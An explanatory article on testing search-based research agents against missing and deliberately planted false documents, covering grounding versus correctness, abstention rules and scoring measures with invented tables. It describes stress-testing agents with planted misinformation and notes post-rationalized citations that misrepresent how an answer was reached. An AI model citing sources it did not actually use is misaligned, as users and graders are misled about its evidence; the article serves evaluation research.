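# Testing research agents with misleading and missing sources

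## Research agents and what it means for an answer to be grounded

A research agent is a language model that searches a collection of documents, reads the results and searches again before it answers a question or writes a report. The collection may be the open web, a company's files, or a fixed library built for an experiment. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI in scientific work, lists OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit among the products. Some papers call these systems search agents and others call them deep research agents, but there is no agreed distinction between the terms.

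People use research agents because a model's memory has gaps and goes out of date, and because they can check an answer that comes with citations. Both advantages depend on the documents the agent retrieves. Evidence may be missing, meaning that nothing the agent can retrieve is enough to answer the question. The agent may also retrieve a misleading document, which points towards a wrong answer because it is false, out of date, or true but about a different question. Testing for both problems requires controlling what the agent can find and recording more about each answer than whether it was right.

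### From question to cited answer

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone asks an agent how many patients a drug trial enrolled. The trial's record in a public registry, where sponsors file the details of their studies, gives the figure as 412. A news item wrongly gives it as 650.

The agent first writes some reasoning and a search query, perhaps the drug's name followed by "trial enrolment". A search tool then returns a ranked list of results. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents through the same set-up in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*. Their search tool returned five results per query, each with an identifier, a score and a snippet of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A second tool fetched the full text of any document the agent chose to open. The software adds every query, result and piece of reasoning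 to a history, which the model reads before it searches again, opens another document or gives a final answer. On the drug-trial question, a first search might return the company's home page, a second the news item, and a third, using the trial's registration number, the registry record.

The model mostly determines how long this loop continues. Liu and colleagues cut off any run that reached 128 turns or 150 minutes, but the median number of searches per question was between 14 and 33, depending on the agent. The agents opened a median of only one to three documents in full, so they worked largely from snippets. More searching did not bring better answers, and the most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, searched least. Agents tended to find useful documents early or not at all, and runs that ended in a wrong answer continued long after useful results had stopped appearing. When an agent stops searching,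 it writes its answer and adds citations if instructed to. Systems that write long reports add more stages around this loop. *Deep Research* (2025), another survey, divides their work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report.

Retrieval-augmented generation is an older and simpler design than a research agent. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and used a retriever to pick the few that best matched a question (five or ten during training). A second model wrote the answer from the question and those passages. Retrieval happens only once, so the model cannot search again if the passages lack the answer. An agent can, but its later queries depend on what it has already read and guessed. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of how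 far search agents rely on prior knowledge, found that in more than half of the agents' queries, the key information came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved document.

This makes an agent harder to test. In retrieval-augmented generation, an experimenter can choose exactly which passages the model receives, but testing an agent requires controlling the whole searchable collection and logging what each run retrieved. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built such a collection for *BrowseComp-Plus*, with 830 hard questions and about 100,000 documents, and had people label the documents that held the evidence. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, answered 14.6% of the questions correctly when it had to find the evidence with a keyword search and 93.5% when given the labelled documents directly, so a test of reading alone would have missed nearly all of the difficulty.

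### Grounded and correct

An answer is correct if it matches what the test's designers have set as the truth, wherever the answer came from. It is grounded if the documents the agent retrieved support it, whether or not those documents are true. In the drug-trial example, only 412 is correct, but either figure can be grounded.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) defined grounding in terms of what a reader would accept. A statement *s* is attributable to source passages *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*." The passages need not contain the statement word for word. If a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, a reader can work out that he was 25 when the album appeared, so that statement passes. Rashkin and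 colleagues deliberately left truth out of the test and treated the quality of the source as something to measure separately. If a news item says that a trial enrolled 650 patients, that statement is attributable to the news item even if the number is wrong.

Crossing the two properties gives four outcomes. Abstention, an explicit statement that the available evidence does not answer the question, makes a fifth.

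| Outcome | In the drug-trial example | Grounded | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded and correct | Retrieves the registry record and answers 412 | Yes | Yes |
| Correct from memory | Retrieves pages with no enrolment figure and answers 412 | No | Yes |
| Faithful to a false document | Retrieves the news item and answers 650 | Yes | No |
| Neither | Retrieves pages with no enrolment figure and answers 500 | No | No |
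| Abstention | States that it found no reliable enrolment figure | No figure to judge | No figure to judge |

If the news item is the only source for 650, an agent that gives this wrong answer very probably took it from there. This is false-answer adoption, the repetition of the particular wrong answer that a planted document states. The other wrong answer, 500, cannot be traced to any source. Abstention is a failure if the registry record was available to find, but people disagree about what an agent should do when it can find only the news item. A grounded answer can still be wrong, since an agent that retrieves both documents can give either document's figure and count as grounded.

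Papers often use "faithful" to mean "grounded". *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), which tests question answering in modern Greek, scores faithfulness separately from correctness because a model can state a fact that it did not get from the supplied passages. *Orbit AI* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions about a company's records, notes that a response can be faithful but incorrect, for example when an agent reports missing evidence on a question that had an answer. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) sorts claims about a neighbourhood by source and correctness into four classes much like those in the table. However, it treats the supplied text as true, so it counts any wrong claim drawn from that text as a misreading. A test with false documents needs to distinguish misreading a true record from accurately repeating a false one.

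Groundedness can also be judged for a whole answer or for each claim in it. In the answer "412 patients at 30 hospitals", for example, the source may support only the number of patients. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a comparison of systems that answer questions about long past conversations, counted an answer as fully grounded only if the source supported every checkable claim in it. Between 55.4% and 73.6% of answers were both correct and fully grounded, depending on the system. The systems with the higher shares also made about half as many claims per answer, so part of their advantage came from brevity.

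A harder problem is that grounding describes the finished answer and not how the model arrived at it. An agent might produce 412 from memory, then find the registry record and cite it. A grader who compares the answer with the documents can't distinguish this from the work of an agent that read the record first. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany already has "Berlin" in memory and can look for a passage containing the word to cite. They call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. They estimate that up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were unfaithful.

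### What an accuracy score leaves out

A grader who checks only whether the answer is 412 passes both the agent that read the registry record and the agent that remembered the number. The same grader fails the agent that repeated the news item, the one that made up a figure and the one that reported finding none, although these failures need different fixes. Two of the agents that Liu and colleagues tested, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 69.2% and 68.6% on the same questions. But Kimi had already retrieved a document sufficient for the answer in just over half of its failures, while DeepSeek had not retrieved one in most of its failures.

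Systems can also rank differently on accuracy than on use of evidence. With the same search tool, GPT-5 answered 70.1% of Chen and colleagues' questions correctly and o3 answered 63.5%, but 91.8% of o3's citations pointed to documents that people had labelled as evidence, compared with 83.4% of GPT-5's. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) split more than 28,000 runs into steps and checked whether retrieved evidence supported each step of reasoning. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, had the highest answer scores. The model without this training, given a few worked examples in its prompt, had the most grounded reasoning, but only about 27% of its reasoning steps were supported. Training did make agents answer less often without good evidence. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026), a much smaller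 study of questions about research papers, found that whether the cited text supported an answer did not predict whether the answer was right.

Closed-book runs, in which the model gets the question but no documents, help to expose answers from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* applied this test to BrowseComp, the set of difficult web-search questions from which Chen and colleagues drew theirs. One model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts without any tools. Lewis and colleagues had seen a milder form of the effect in 2020, when their system answered 11.8% of questions correctly among those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

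A closed-book success shows that the model could have answered from memory, but it may still have used the documents when it had them. Still, if a model answers 412 without any documents, this trial is a poor test of whether it reads registries. Shao and colleagues dropped questions that agents answered correctly without searching. Another remedy is to ask about very recent facts. All the agents in *LiveBrowseComp* scored below 2% closed-book on its new questions, which depend on facts from the previous 90 days. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), also built on fresh knowledge, reports scores below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them, so recency may not remove every answer that a model can recall or guess.

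### Why a failed search looks like a successful one

A search tool ranks documents by how well they match a query and returns the top few, however poor the match. If the registry record were removed from the collection, a search for the trial's enrolment would still return five results. These might include a press release about the drug, the record of a different trial of the same drug with its own patient count, and the false news item. All of them would look relevant, and the list would have the same form as one that contains the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) write in *Search Engines Never Say No* that "a miss looks exactly like a hit". They deleted the passages that answered a set of questions from an index of Wikipedia and let agents search it as usual. Of the agents' wrong answers, 65% copied a span of text from an irrelevant passage returned by the tool.

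Allowing a model to return nothing does not solve this problem. Chauhan's system picked four pages from a research paper and asked a model to cite the page that held the answer, or none. In 45 cases the right page was not among the four. The model returned nothing in 14 of these cases and cited a wrong page in 24. In the other seven it cited a correct page, helped by a list of figure and table captions also in the prompt. These are small numbers from one system, but checking only the blank responses would have missed the 24 wrong citations.

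### Earlier tests of reading

Earlier tests studied both conditions by giving a model one short passage and a question. Many used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One model correctly named John Elway as the quarterback aged 38 in a Super Bowl, but switched to Jeff Dean after the researchers added a sentence about Dean's jersey number in a "Champ Bowl". With the most damaging of several candidate sentences, sixteen models' average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 75% to 36%. People lost only 3.4 points when the added sentence was chosen at random from the candidates. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, partly attributed this weakness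 to SQuAD's guarantee that the passage contained the answer, which let a model pick the phrase that looked most likely without checking it. Their SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 questions that the passage did not answer, each with a plausible wrong answer in the text, and gave credit for abstaining. A system that scored 86% on the old test scored 66% on the new one.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues made the passage itself false by replacing the answer wherever it appeared. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war in 1917. They then counted how often a model gave the original answer, the substitute or something else. Models trained on news questions gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) later found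 that a model trained to read several passages at once seldom fell back on memory in this way. Longpre and colleagues regarded "Taiwan" as the ideal response because the passage supports it. By that standard, an agent that finds only the false news item and answers 650 has done what it should.

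## What an agent should do when evidence is missing, false or in conflict

An agent that can find only the false news item about the drug trial might answer 650, decline to answer, give a figure from memory, or report 650 with a warning. The test's designers must decide which of these counts as a success before they score anything, and the rules differ between published tests. The decision is harder for false evidence than for missing evidence, because the two require different checks.

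### Enough information and true information

Evidence is missing when the available passages are not sufficient to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in them. "Plausible" means only that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks where someone was born. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

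Joren and colleagues deliberately left the true answer out of this definition because a deployed system has no answer key. They explicitly allow for passages that contain an incorrect answer, so by this definition the news item is sufficient evidence for the trial's enrolment.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gives the example of a passage that answers the question "Who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you'?" by naming Tami Lynn. If her name is changed to "Anne Archer", the passage still reads well, matches the question and supplies an answer. A sufficiency check compares the passage with the question to see whether it has enough information to answer it, so even a perfect check would pass the edited version. To catch the error, a model has to compare the passage with something else, such as another document or its own memory. Joren and colleagues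 allow contradictory information to count as insufficient, so a sufficiency check can help when a true passage sits beside the false one, but not when the false passage is alone.

A test suite has to specify when an agent should abstain because evidence is missing. Joren and colleagues describe the ideal as answering if the passages and the model's memory are together enough, and otherwise abstaining or asking for more information. Leading models in their study answered correctly between 35% and 62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. These answers would pass if the suite required only correctness, but fail if it required grounding in the passages. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests questions that the sources only partly cover, so the agent should answer one part and abstain on another. If an agent's sources give the trial's 30 hospitals but no patient count, it should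 report the hospitals and state that it could not find the count. A research agent can also search again, so it should abstain only once further searching is unlikely to help or it has used up its budget.

### Four responses to a false document

One view is that a model should follow the text it receives. In FaithEval, a test described in *aiXamine* (2025), the correct answer is "unknown" when the text lacks the answer, "conflict" when passages disagree, and the text's own answer when the text contradicts common knowledge. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models often revert to common knowledge in this last case, which the test marks as wrong. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) also includes questions that a model must answer from a counterfactual passage. This rule works best when the user is asking about the document itself, such as a contract, a novel or a price list newer than the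 model's training data. A model that answered questions about the price list from memory could give outdated prices. The rule fails when the user wants to know about the world. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a search engine that in May 2024 advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. Both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, one a forum joke and the other a satirical article.

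Setiawan requires abstention, which makes most sense when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Pham Van and Tran give one point for a correct answer, take one away for a wrong answer and give nothing for abstaining. An answer with probability *q* of being right then has an expected score of 2*q* − 1, so a model should answer only if *q* is above one half. If a wrong answer lost three points instead, the model would need to be more than 75% sure. Abstention is weak as a general rule because almost any document could be false, and an agent that abstained on that possibility alone would almost never answer.

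A model could also answer from memory, which is the best response when the fact is well known and stable and the document is absurd. Even then, models have trouble ignoring the document. In one task from *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), the model had to ignore the supplied passage and give the answer it would have given without it. GPT-5.2 did so 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Relying on memory also defeats the purpose of searching, and memory may be no more reliable than the documents. On Pham Van and Tran's questions, a Qwen model working without documents was right 43.4% of the time and wrong 44.6% of the time.

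The remaining view is that a model should report the conflict. Sun and colleagues expect a model that receives two contradictory passages to acknowledge both answers and explain the contradiction. The user can then weigh the sources, which is useful when the disagreement is real. But this response can give a false document the same standing as a true one, and someone who asked how many patients a trial enrolled may not be able to choose between 412 and 650. If the agent has found only the news item, the only conflict it could report is with its own memory.

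Pham Van and Tran show why none of these works as a fixed rule. If a share *π* of the documents in a deployment are right, a method that ignores *π* has an overall score of *π* times its score on right documents plus (1 − *π*) times its score on wrong ones. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In their experiments, methods that follow the supplied text typically score around 70 on right documents and −60 on wrong ones. A method with those scores gets 57 overall if 90% of documents are right and −8 if 40% are. Always abstaining scores zero in either case, so it is the better rule when fewer than about 46% of documents are right. Similarly, the mix of true and false documents in a test suite can determine which rule scores best. On a suite made only of false documents, a system that never answers would get the best safety score.

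An agent that notices a conflict still has to work out which source to believe. Pham Van and Tran examined AdaCAD, a method that pushes a model's answer towards the document more strongly the more the document changes the model's predictions. When the documents were false, the average strength of this push was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). The size of a disagreement was therefore no guide to which side was right. To judge that, a system needs separate evidence about each source and an estimate of how often such documents are right. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) likewise makes trust depend on the source. Claude may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites.

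### Matching the response to the kind of conflict

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, sort conflicts between sources by cause and set an expected behaviour for each kind. They gathered 458 queries, each with about nine Google Search results, and had people with linguistic expertise label the kind of conflict in each set of results.

| Kind of conflict | Example query | Expected behaviour | Cases |
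|---|---|---|---|
| None | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt or alternatives | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally | 115 |
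| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the most recent figure, with older ones as optional background | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregard the inaccurate source and answer from reliable ones | 5 |

Under this scheme, an answer can fail even if it is correct and cited. One response to the *Prison Break* query gave the true premiere date, 4 April 2017, but added from another source that the season was released on 30 May. Cattan and colleagues marked it wrong for trying to reconcile a true source with a false one. Presenting the dates as two rival answers would also fail, although Sun and colleagues ask for this when two passages disagree.

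The kinds of conflict are not easy to tell apart. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which seem to contradict each other. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different things, such as company divisions and the first cars. An agent that works mainly from snippets, as those in Liu and colleagues' study did, could report a dispute where none exists. The best model that Cattan and colleagues tested identified the kind of conflict correctly for 65.3% of queries. With ordinary instructions, between 59.4% and 68.3% of models' responses followed the expected behaviour. Telling the models which kind of conflict they faced raised this by 24 points on average, so much of the difficulty lay in recognising the situation. Without that help, the best performer handled conflicting opinions properly only 36.2% of the time, and its failures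 often involved giving only one side. Models frequently hedged when the sources agreed or when some were just out of date.

The scheme offers less guidance on false documents. Only five of the 458 cases involved misinformation, which Cattan and colleagues attribute to search engines demoting unreliable pages. In those cases, other results contradicted the false one. If one result gives a false answer and the rest give none, the scheme counts the set as having no conflict, so the agent should answer directly and express no doubt. Setiawan requires the opposite response to the same evidence.

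### When a model has grounds to object

In Setiawan's misleading condition, the model receives one edited passage and four passages that do not contain the answer. The prompt tells it to use only the context, and any answer counts as a failure, even a correct one. The model seems to have little reason to reject the edited passage, since the other four do not contradict it. The instruction rules out memory, which would seldom have helped, because the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly without documents. Some edits were noticeably wrong. In a sample of 200, Setiawan found 26 that inserted the wrong kind of thing. In most of the others, the false passage looks just like a true one.

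Suppose the model receives the same passage naming Anne Archer whether she or Tami Lynn recorded the song. Any rule that uses only the passage must then respond the same way in both cases. Any answer it gives will be wrong in one of them, and abstaining will withhold a true and well-supported answer if Archer recorded the song. *DRNoise* (2026), a benchmark that adds a false document to what research agents can search, proves more generally that if the records an agent has seen fit two different answers, no rule based only on those records can guarantee the right one.

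Setiawan's benchmark does not measure the harm of distrusting a lone true passage. On the questions drawn from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the true passage appears three or five times in the conditions where the model should answer. A model could do well by rejecting any answer that appears in only one passage, without judging whether the passage was true. A fairer comparison would place one true passage among the same four irrelevant ones.

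Requiring systems to abstain still measures something useful. A user who receives "Anne Archer" has received a false answer, and the share of false passages that lead to an answer shows how exposed a system is to them, though not whether it can tell true from false. Pham Van and Tran's method for weighing a model's knowledge against a document did not improve results on questions where the model lacked the knowledge. Setiawan suggests that future work look for signals outside the model, such as agreement between passages or a second search.

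A test of discernment must therefore give the agent access to a refutation or a usable sign of unreliability. The search tool must be able to return it within the budget, and the instructions must allow the agent to act on it. A refutation must also concern the same thing as the false claim. A registry record from a different trial or from an early stage of recruitment does not refute the news item. Missing records also need care. A search snippet that lists no late deliveries does not show that a supplier delivered every shipment on time, unless the agent has reason to think the list is complete.

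A sign that a document is unreliable is weaker evidence against it than a refutation. *DRNoise* does not count a document's wording, genre or prestige as a refutation. An old date or an anonymous author can justify doubt, but only if documents with that feature are wrong more often. If a test suite's anonymous posts are false no more often than its official reports, an agent has no reason to trust them less for being anonymous.

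Rejecting a false answer can take less evidence than finding the true one. Suppose the agent learns from a reliable record that the drug trial ran at 30 hospitals and that none enrolled more than 15 patients. The total cannot exceed 450, which rules out the news item's figure of 650 but does not establish the correct figure of 412. An agent that rejects 650 and states that it could not find the exact figure has handled the evidence well. A test suite that accepts only 412 would give it the same score as an agent that repeated the news item.

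### Stopping before finding the refutation

Placing a refutation in the collection does not ensure that an agent finds it. *DRNoise* models the chance that an agent adopts a false answer it has already seen. Let *r* be the chance that its searches return a refutation before it stops. Let *δ*₀ be the chance that it gives the false answer without having obtained a refutation, and *δ*₁ the chance that it does so after obtaining one. The overall chance of false-answer adoption, *d*, is then

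*d* = (1 − *r*)*δ*₀ + *rδ*₁.

Suppose that *r* is 0.6, *δ*₀ is 0.9 and *δ*₁ is 0.2. The agent stops without a refutation 40% of the time, which contributes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to *d*. It obtains one 60% of the time, which contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so *d* is 0.48. If the agent always used refutations properly, *d* would fall only to 0.36. If it instead obtained a refutation 90% of the time but used it no better than before, *d* would fall to 0.27. An agent that always obtained a refutation and ignored it 48% of the time would have the same *d* as the original agent but would need a different fix. A test can tell the two agents apart only if it records whether a refutation came back before the answer.

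This equation holds for any agent, so the paper's stronger result is the one about refutations that take several steps to obtain. To check the news item, for example, an agent might have to find the trial's registration number, then the registry entry, then the enrolment figure inside it. Suppose the agent has a 0.2 chance of stopping before each step, and always completes the step if it continues. The chance that it completes all three is 0.8³ = 0.512. In the other 48.8% of runs it stops too early and gives the false answer, even though it never repeats the falsehood once it has a refutation. With *m* steps and a stopping chance of *s* before each, the chance of a false answer is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*.

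A larger search budget does not change this figure, because an agent that has stopped leaves the rest unused. Searches that sometimes fail make matters worse, since each failure gives the agent another opportunity to stop. If only half of its searches complete a step, the agent's chance of getting through each step falls to two thirds, however many searches it is allowed. It gets through all three steps in about 30% of runs and adopts the false answer in the other 70%.

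These figures rest on strong assumptions: the agent always gives the false answer when it stops early (*δ*₀ = 1), it always uses a refutation properly (*δ*₁ = 0), and the records it finds are true. If the agent abstained in half of the cases where it stopped early, adoption in the first example would be 24.4% instead of 48.8%. The proof also sets a worst-case limit for agents whose chance of stopping never exceeds *s* and whose chance of progress never falls below a stated minimum. Both conditions must hold at every point before the refutation appears, which averages over many runs cannot establish. Including a refutation in the collection is not enough to meet the second condition, because an agent might never search for it. *DRNoise* does not estimate these chances for real agents, so 48.8% is an illustration and not a forecast. The figure also excludes wrong answers other than the planted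 one.

The same agent can score perfectly in the clean condition, where the false document is absent. In the paper's construction, the agent stops early only after it sees a document that states an answer outright; otherwise it always follows the records to the end. Testing only in the clean condition would therefore not reveal how often it stops too soon.

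## Outcomes to count and ways to score them

What counts as a success depends on the condition, so a test suite should record what the agent did before applying a scoring rule. When the collection contains both the registry record and the false news item, a run on the drug-trial question can end in seven ways.

| Outcome | How the run ends |
|---|---|
| Correct | Answers 412 |
| False-answer adoption | Answers 650 |
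| Other wrong answer | Answers 500 |
| Abstention | States that it could not establish the figure |
| Conflict reported | Gives both 412 and 650 and explains that the sources disagree |
| Search budget exhausted | Reaches its search limit without answering |
| Malformed output | Stops without an answer that a grader can read |

Merging any two of these outcomes loses information. Correct answers, false-answer adoptions and other wrong answers all give the user a single figure. Combining the two kinds of wrong answer hides whether the planted document caused the error, and combining either kind with correct answers hides how often the agent was right. The other four outcomes give no single figure, for different reasons. An abstention suggests that the agent found the evidence too weak, and a conflict report suggests that it found evidence on both sides. An agent that exhausted its budget might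 have answered with more searches, while a malformed output may be only a software fault. Merging an answer with a non-answer hides how often the agent answered at all.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combines correct answers and correct abstentions in one "accuracy" score. On its set of 100 questions without evidence, accuracy is therefore the abstention rate, and a program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would score 100%. Papers also differ in how they score unfinished replies. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) counts empty and cut-off outputs as errors, whereas *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) counts a reasoning model's reply as an abstention if the model runs out of tokens before it finishes reasoning. Even finished replies need a precise rule for what counts as an abstention. Moon compared a grader model that judged the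 whole reply with a program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure". For one model, the grader found abstentions in 20% of replies and the program in 1%.

### Ten invented questions

The table below shows invented results for one agent on ten questions. The missing condition removes the true records. The misleading condition keeps them and adds one false document per question. The agent also answered the clean questions a second time, when prompted to be cautious. Confidence is the agent's own rating of its first clean answer. "Planted" means false-answer adoption, and "wrong" means any other wrong answer.

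| Question | Confidence | Clean | Clean, cautious prompt | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | Correct | Correct | Abstained | Planted |
| 2 | 95 | Correct | Correct | Abstained | Correct |
| 3 | 90 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Planted |
| 4 | 85 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | 80 | Correct | Correct | Abstained | Planted |
| 6 | 75 | Correct | Correct | Abstained | Conflict reported |
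| 7 | 70 | Correct | Abstained | Budget exhausted | Planted |
| 8 | 60 | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Planted |
| 9 | 50 | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| 10 | 40 | Correct | Abstained | Malformed | Wrong |

### Answering too often and abstaining too often

Setiawan uses a pair of measures. The first, HwSA (for "hallucination when should abstain"), is an answer rate:

HwSA = questions answered ÷ questions on which the agent should abstain.

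In the missing condition, the agent answered questions 3, 4 and 8, so HwSA is 3/10, or 30%. Question 4 counts as a failure even though the answer was correct, because the agent must have remembered or guessed it. Questions 7 and 10 count as successes, so an agent that crashed more often would look safer. Setiawan's own test avoids this problem because the models received their passages all at once and the software forced every reply into a fixed format.

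HwSA is suitable only for conditions in which the agent has no access to adequate evidence. In the misleading column, HwSA would be 80%, and the correct answers to questions 2 and 4 would count as failures even though the true records supporting them were available.

An agent can bring HwSA down to zero by never answering, so Setiawan pairs it with FAC, the "false abstention cost":

FAC = abstentions on questions the model can answer ÷ questions the model can answer.

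A model "can answer" a question if it answered correctly with full evidence under one chosen reference prompt. With the ordinary prompt as the reference, the agent can answer eight questions. Under the cautious prompt, it abstained on two of them, 7 and 10, so its FAC is 2/8, or 25%. Its abstention on question 9 doesn't count toward FAC because it had answered that question wrongly under the ordinary prompt.

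FAC cannot show correct answers lost under the reference prompt, because a question answered correctly under that prompt cannot also be an abstention. If the cautious prompt had been the reference, only six questions would have qualified, both prompts would have scored zero, and the results would not have shown the loss of questions 7 and 10. Setiawan's reference prompt told models to abstain if the passages were insufficient, and its FAC with full evidence is zero by construction. Yet models answered 79.3% of questions under it, compared with 91.7% under a prompt without that instruction, and nearly half of the lost answers had been correct.

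A model can also score well on HwSA because it rarely answers anything. Phi-4-mini, one of Setiawan's three models, answered the smallest share of misleading questions but also the smallest share of questions with full evidence. When Setiawan divided the first share by the second, the result was between 48% and 51% for all three models.

### Switching to the planted answer

Neither measure shows whether a false document changed the agent's answer. *DRNoise* measures this with conditional deference:

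Conditional deference = clean-correct questions that switch to the planted answer ÷ clean-correct questions.

The invented agent got eight questions right in the clean condition and gave the planted answer to four of them (1, 5, 7 and 8) in the misleading condition, so its conditional deference is 50%. Question 3 does not count, because the agent was already wrong without the false document.

The agent's accuracy fell by 60 points, from 80% to 20%, but only 40 of those points came from switches to the planted answer. The conflict report on question 6 and the unrelated error on question 10 account for the other 20. If the agent had answered any questions correctly only in the misleading condition, those gains would have offset part of the loss.

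Comparing models by conditional deference can mislead because each model has its own set of clean-correct questions. In *DRNoise*, Qwen3-32B had the lowest rate of five models, at 61.3%, but it solved only about 13 of the 100 clean tasks, while the other four models each solved more than 80. Its rate covers only those few tasks, which were probably easier than average, so it cannot be ranked against the other rates as a measure of robustness. Comparisons between search tools have the same problem. GPT-5.4 switched on all 23 tasks that it had solved with keyword search and on 68 of the 81 that it had solved with a search by meaning, but these were different sets of tasks. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that both systems solved, though the sample would be smaller.

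Yes/no questions also make it hard to tell whether an agent adopted the planted answer or made an ordinary mistake. If the right answer is "yes", the result is "no" in both cases. A test of false-answer adoption needs questions with many plausible wrong answers.

### Credit for abstaining when the documents are bad

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, replaced the search tool with a program that writes each document to order, so that they could set how many documents look trustworthy, are relevant and are factually correct. Their reliability-aware score, RAS, gives more credit for abstaining as the documents get worse. It starts from a reliability *ρ*:

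*ρ* = share that look trustworthy × share that are relevant × share that are factual.

A correct answer scores 1. An abstention or an exhausted budget scores 1 − *ρ*. A wrong answer or a malformed output scores 0. RAS is the average score over all runs.

In the clean condition, *ρ* is 1 and abstaining earns nothing, so the invented agent's RAS equals its accuracy, 0.80. In the missing condition, *ρ* is 0 if no returned document is relevant. One correct answer, five abstentions and one exhausted budget then earn a point each, and RAS is 0.70. In the misleading condition, *ρ* is 0.5 if all the documents the agent received were relevant and looked trustworthy but half were false. Two correct answers and one abstention then earn 2.5 points, and RAS is 0.25. This leaves out the conflict report, for which RAS has no category. It would add 0.05 if the grader counted it as an abstention and 0.10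 if correct.

An agent that always abstains would score 0 in the clean condition but 1.00 in the missing condition and 0.50 in the misleading one, beating the invented agent in both degraded conditions. RAS also gives full credit for correct answers from memory, such as the answer to question 4 in the missing condition, which HwSA counts as a failure. When every document was false, GPT-5-mini still correctly answered 60% of the questions from one of Rousseau and colleagues' datasets, and RAS rewarded all of those answers.

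Because *ρ* includes how a source looks, an agent gets full credit for refusing a relevant and true document on a disreputable-looking site. Rousseau and colleagues intend this because they think no agent should have to rely on a source that appears unreliable.

Rousseau and colleagues also acknowledge that exhausting the budget is not the same as abstaining, but they merged the two outcomes to compare systems with different search limits. This can matter a great deal. When all the sources looked untrustworthy, GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort used up its 100 searches without answering in 62.7% of runs, and RAS treats each of these like an immediate "I don't know". They mention 0.5 − *ρ* as a possible score for an exhausted budget. With fully reliable documents that would be −0.5, which is worse than the zero for a wrong answer. Their other remedy is to divide the total usage of the runs,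 in tokens and searches, by the total RAS, which penalizes long, fruitless searches.

### Ranking answers by confidence

The measures so far take the agent's decision to answer as given. A risk–coverage curve shows what share of questions the agent would answer (coverage), and what share of those answers would be wrong (risk), if it answered only when its confidence was above a given threshold.

In the clean column, answering only the two most confident questions gives 20% coverage and no risk. Adding question 3 raises coverage to 30% and risk to one in three. At 80% coverage the risk is one in eight, and at full coverage it is two in ten. Setiawan summarises the curve by averaging the risk after each successive answer, which gives the area under it:

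Area = (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 2/9 + 2/10) ÷ 10 = 0.164.

The area would have been 0.031 if the two errors had been the least confident answers, and 0.486 if they had been the most confident. Accuracy is 80% in all three cases, so the differences in area come from how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

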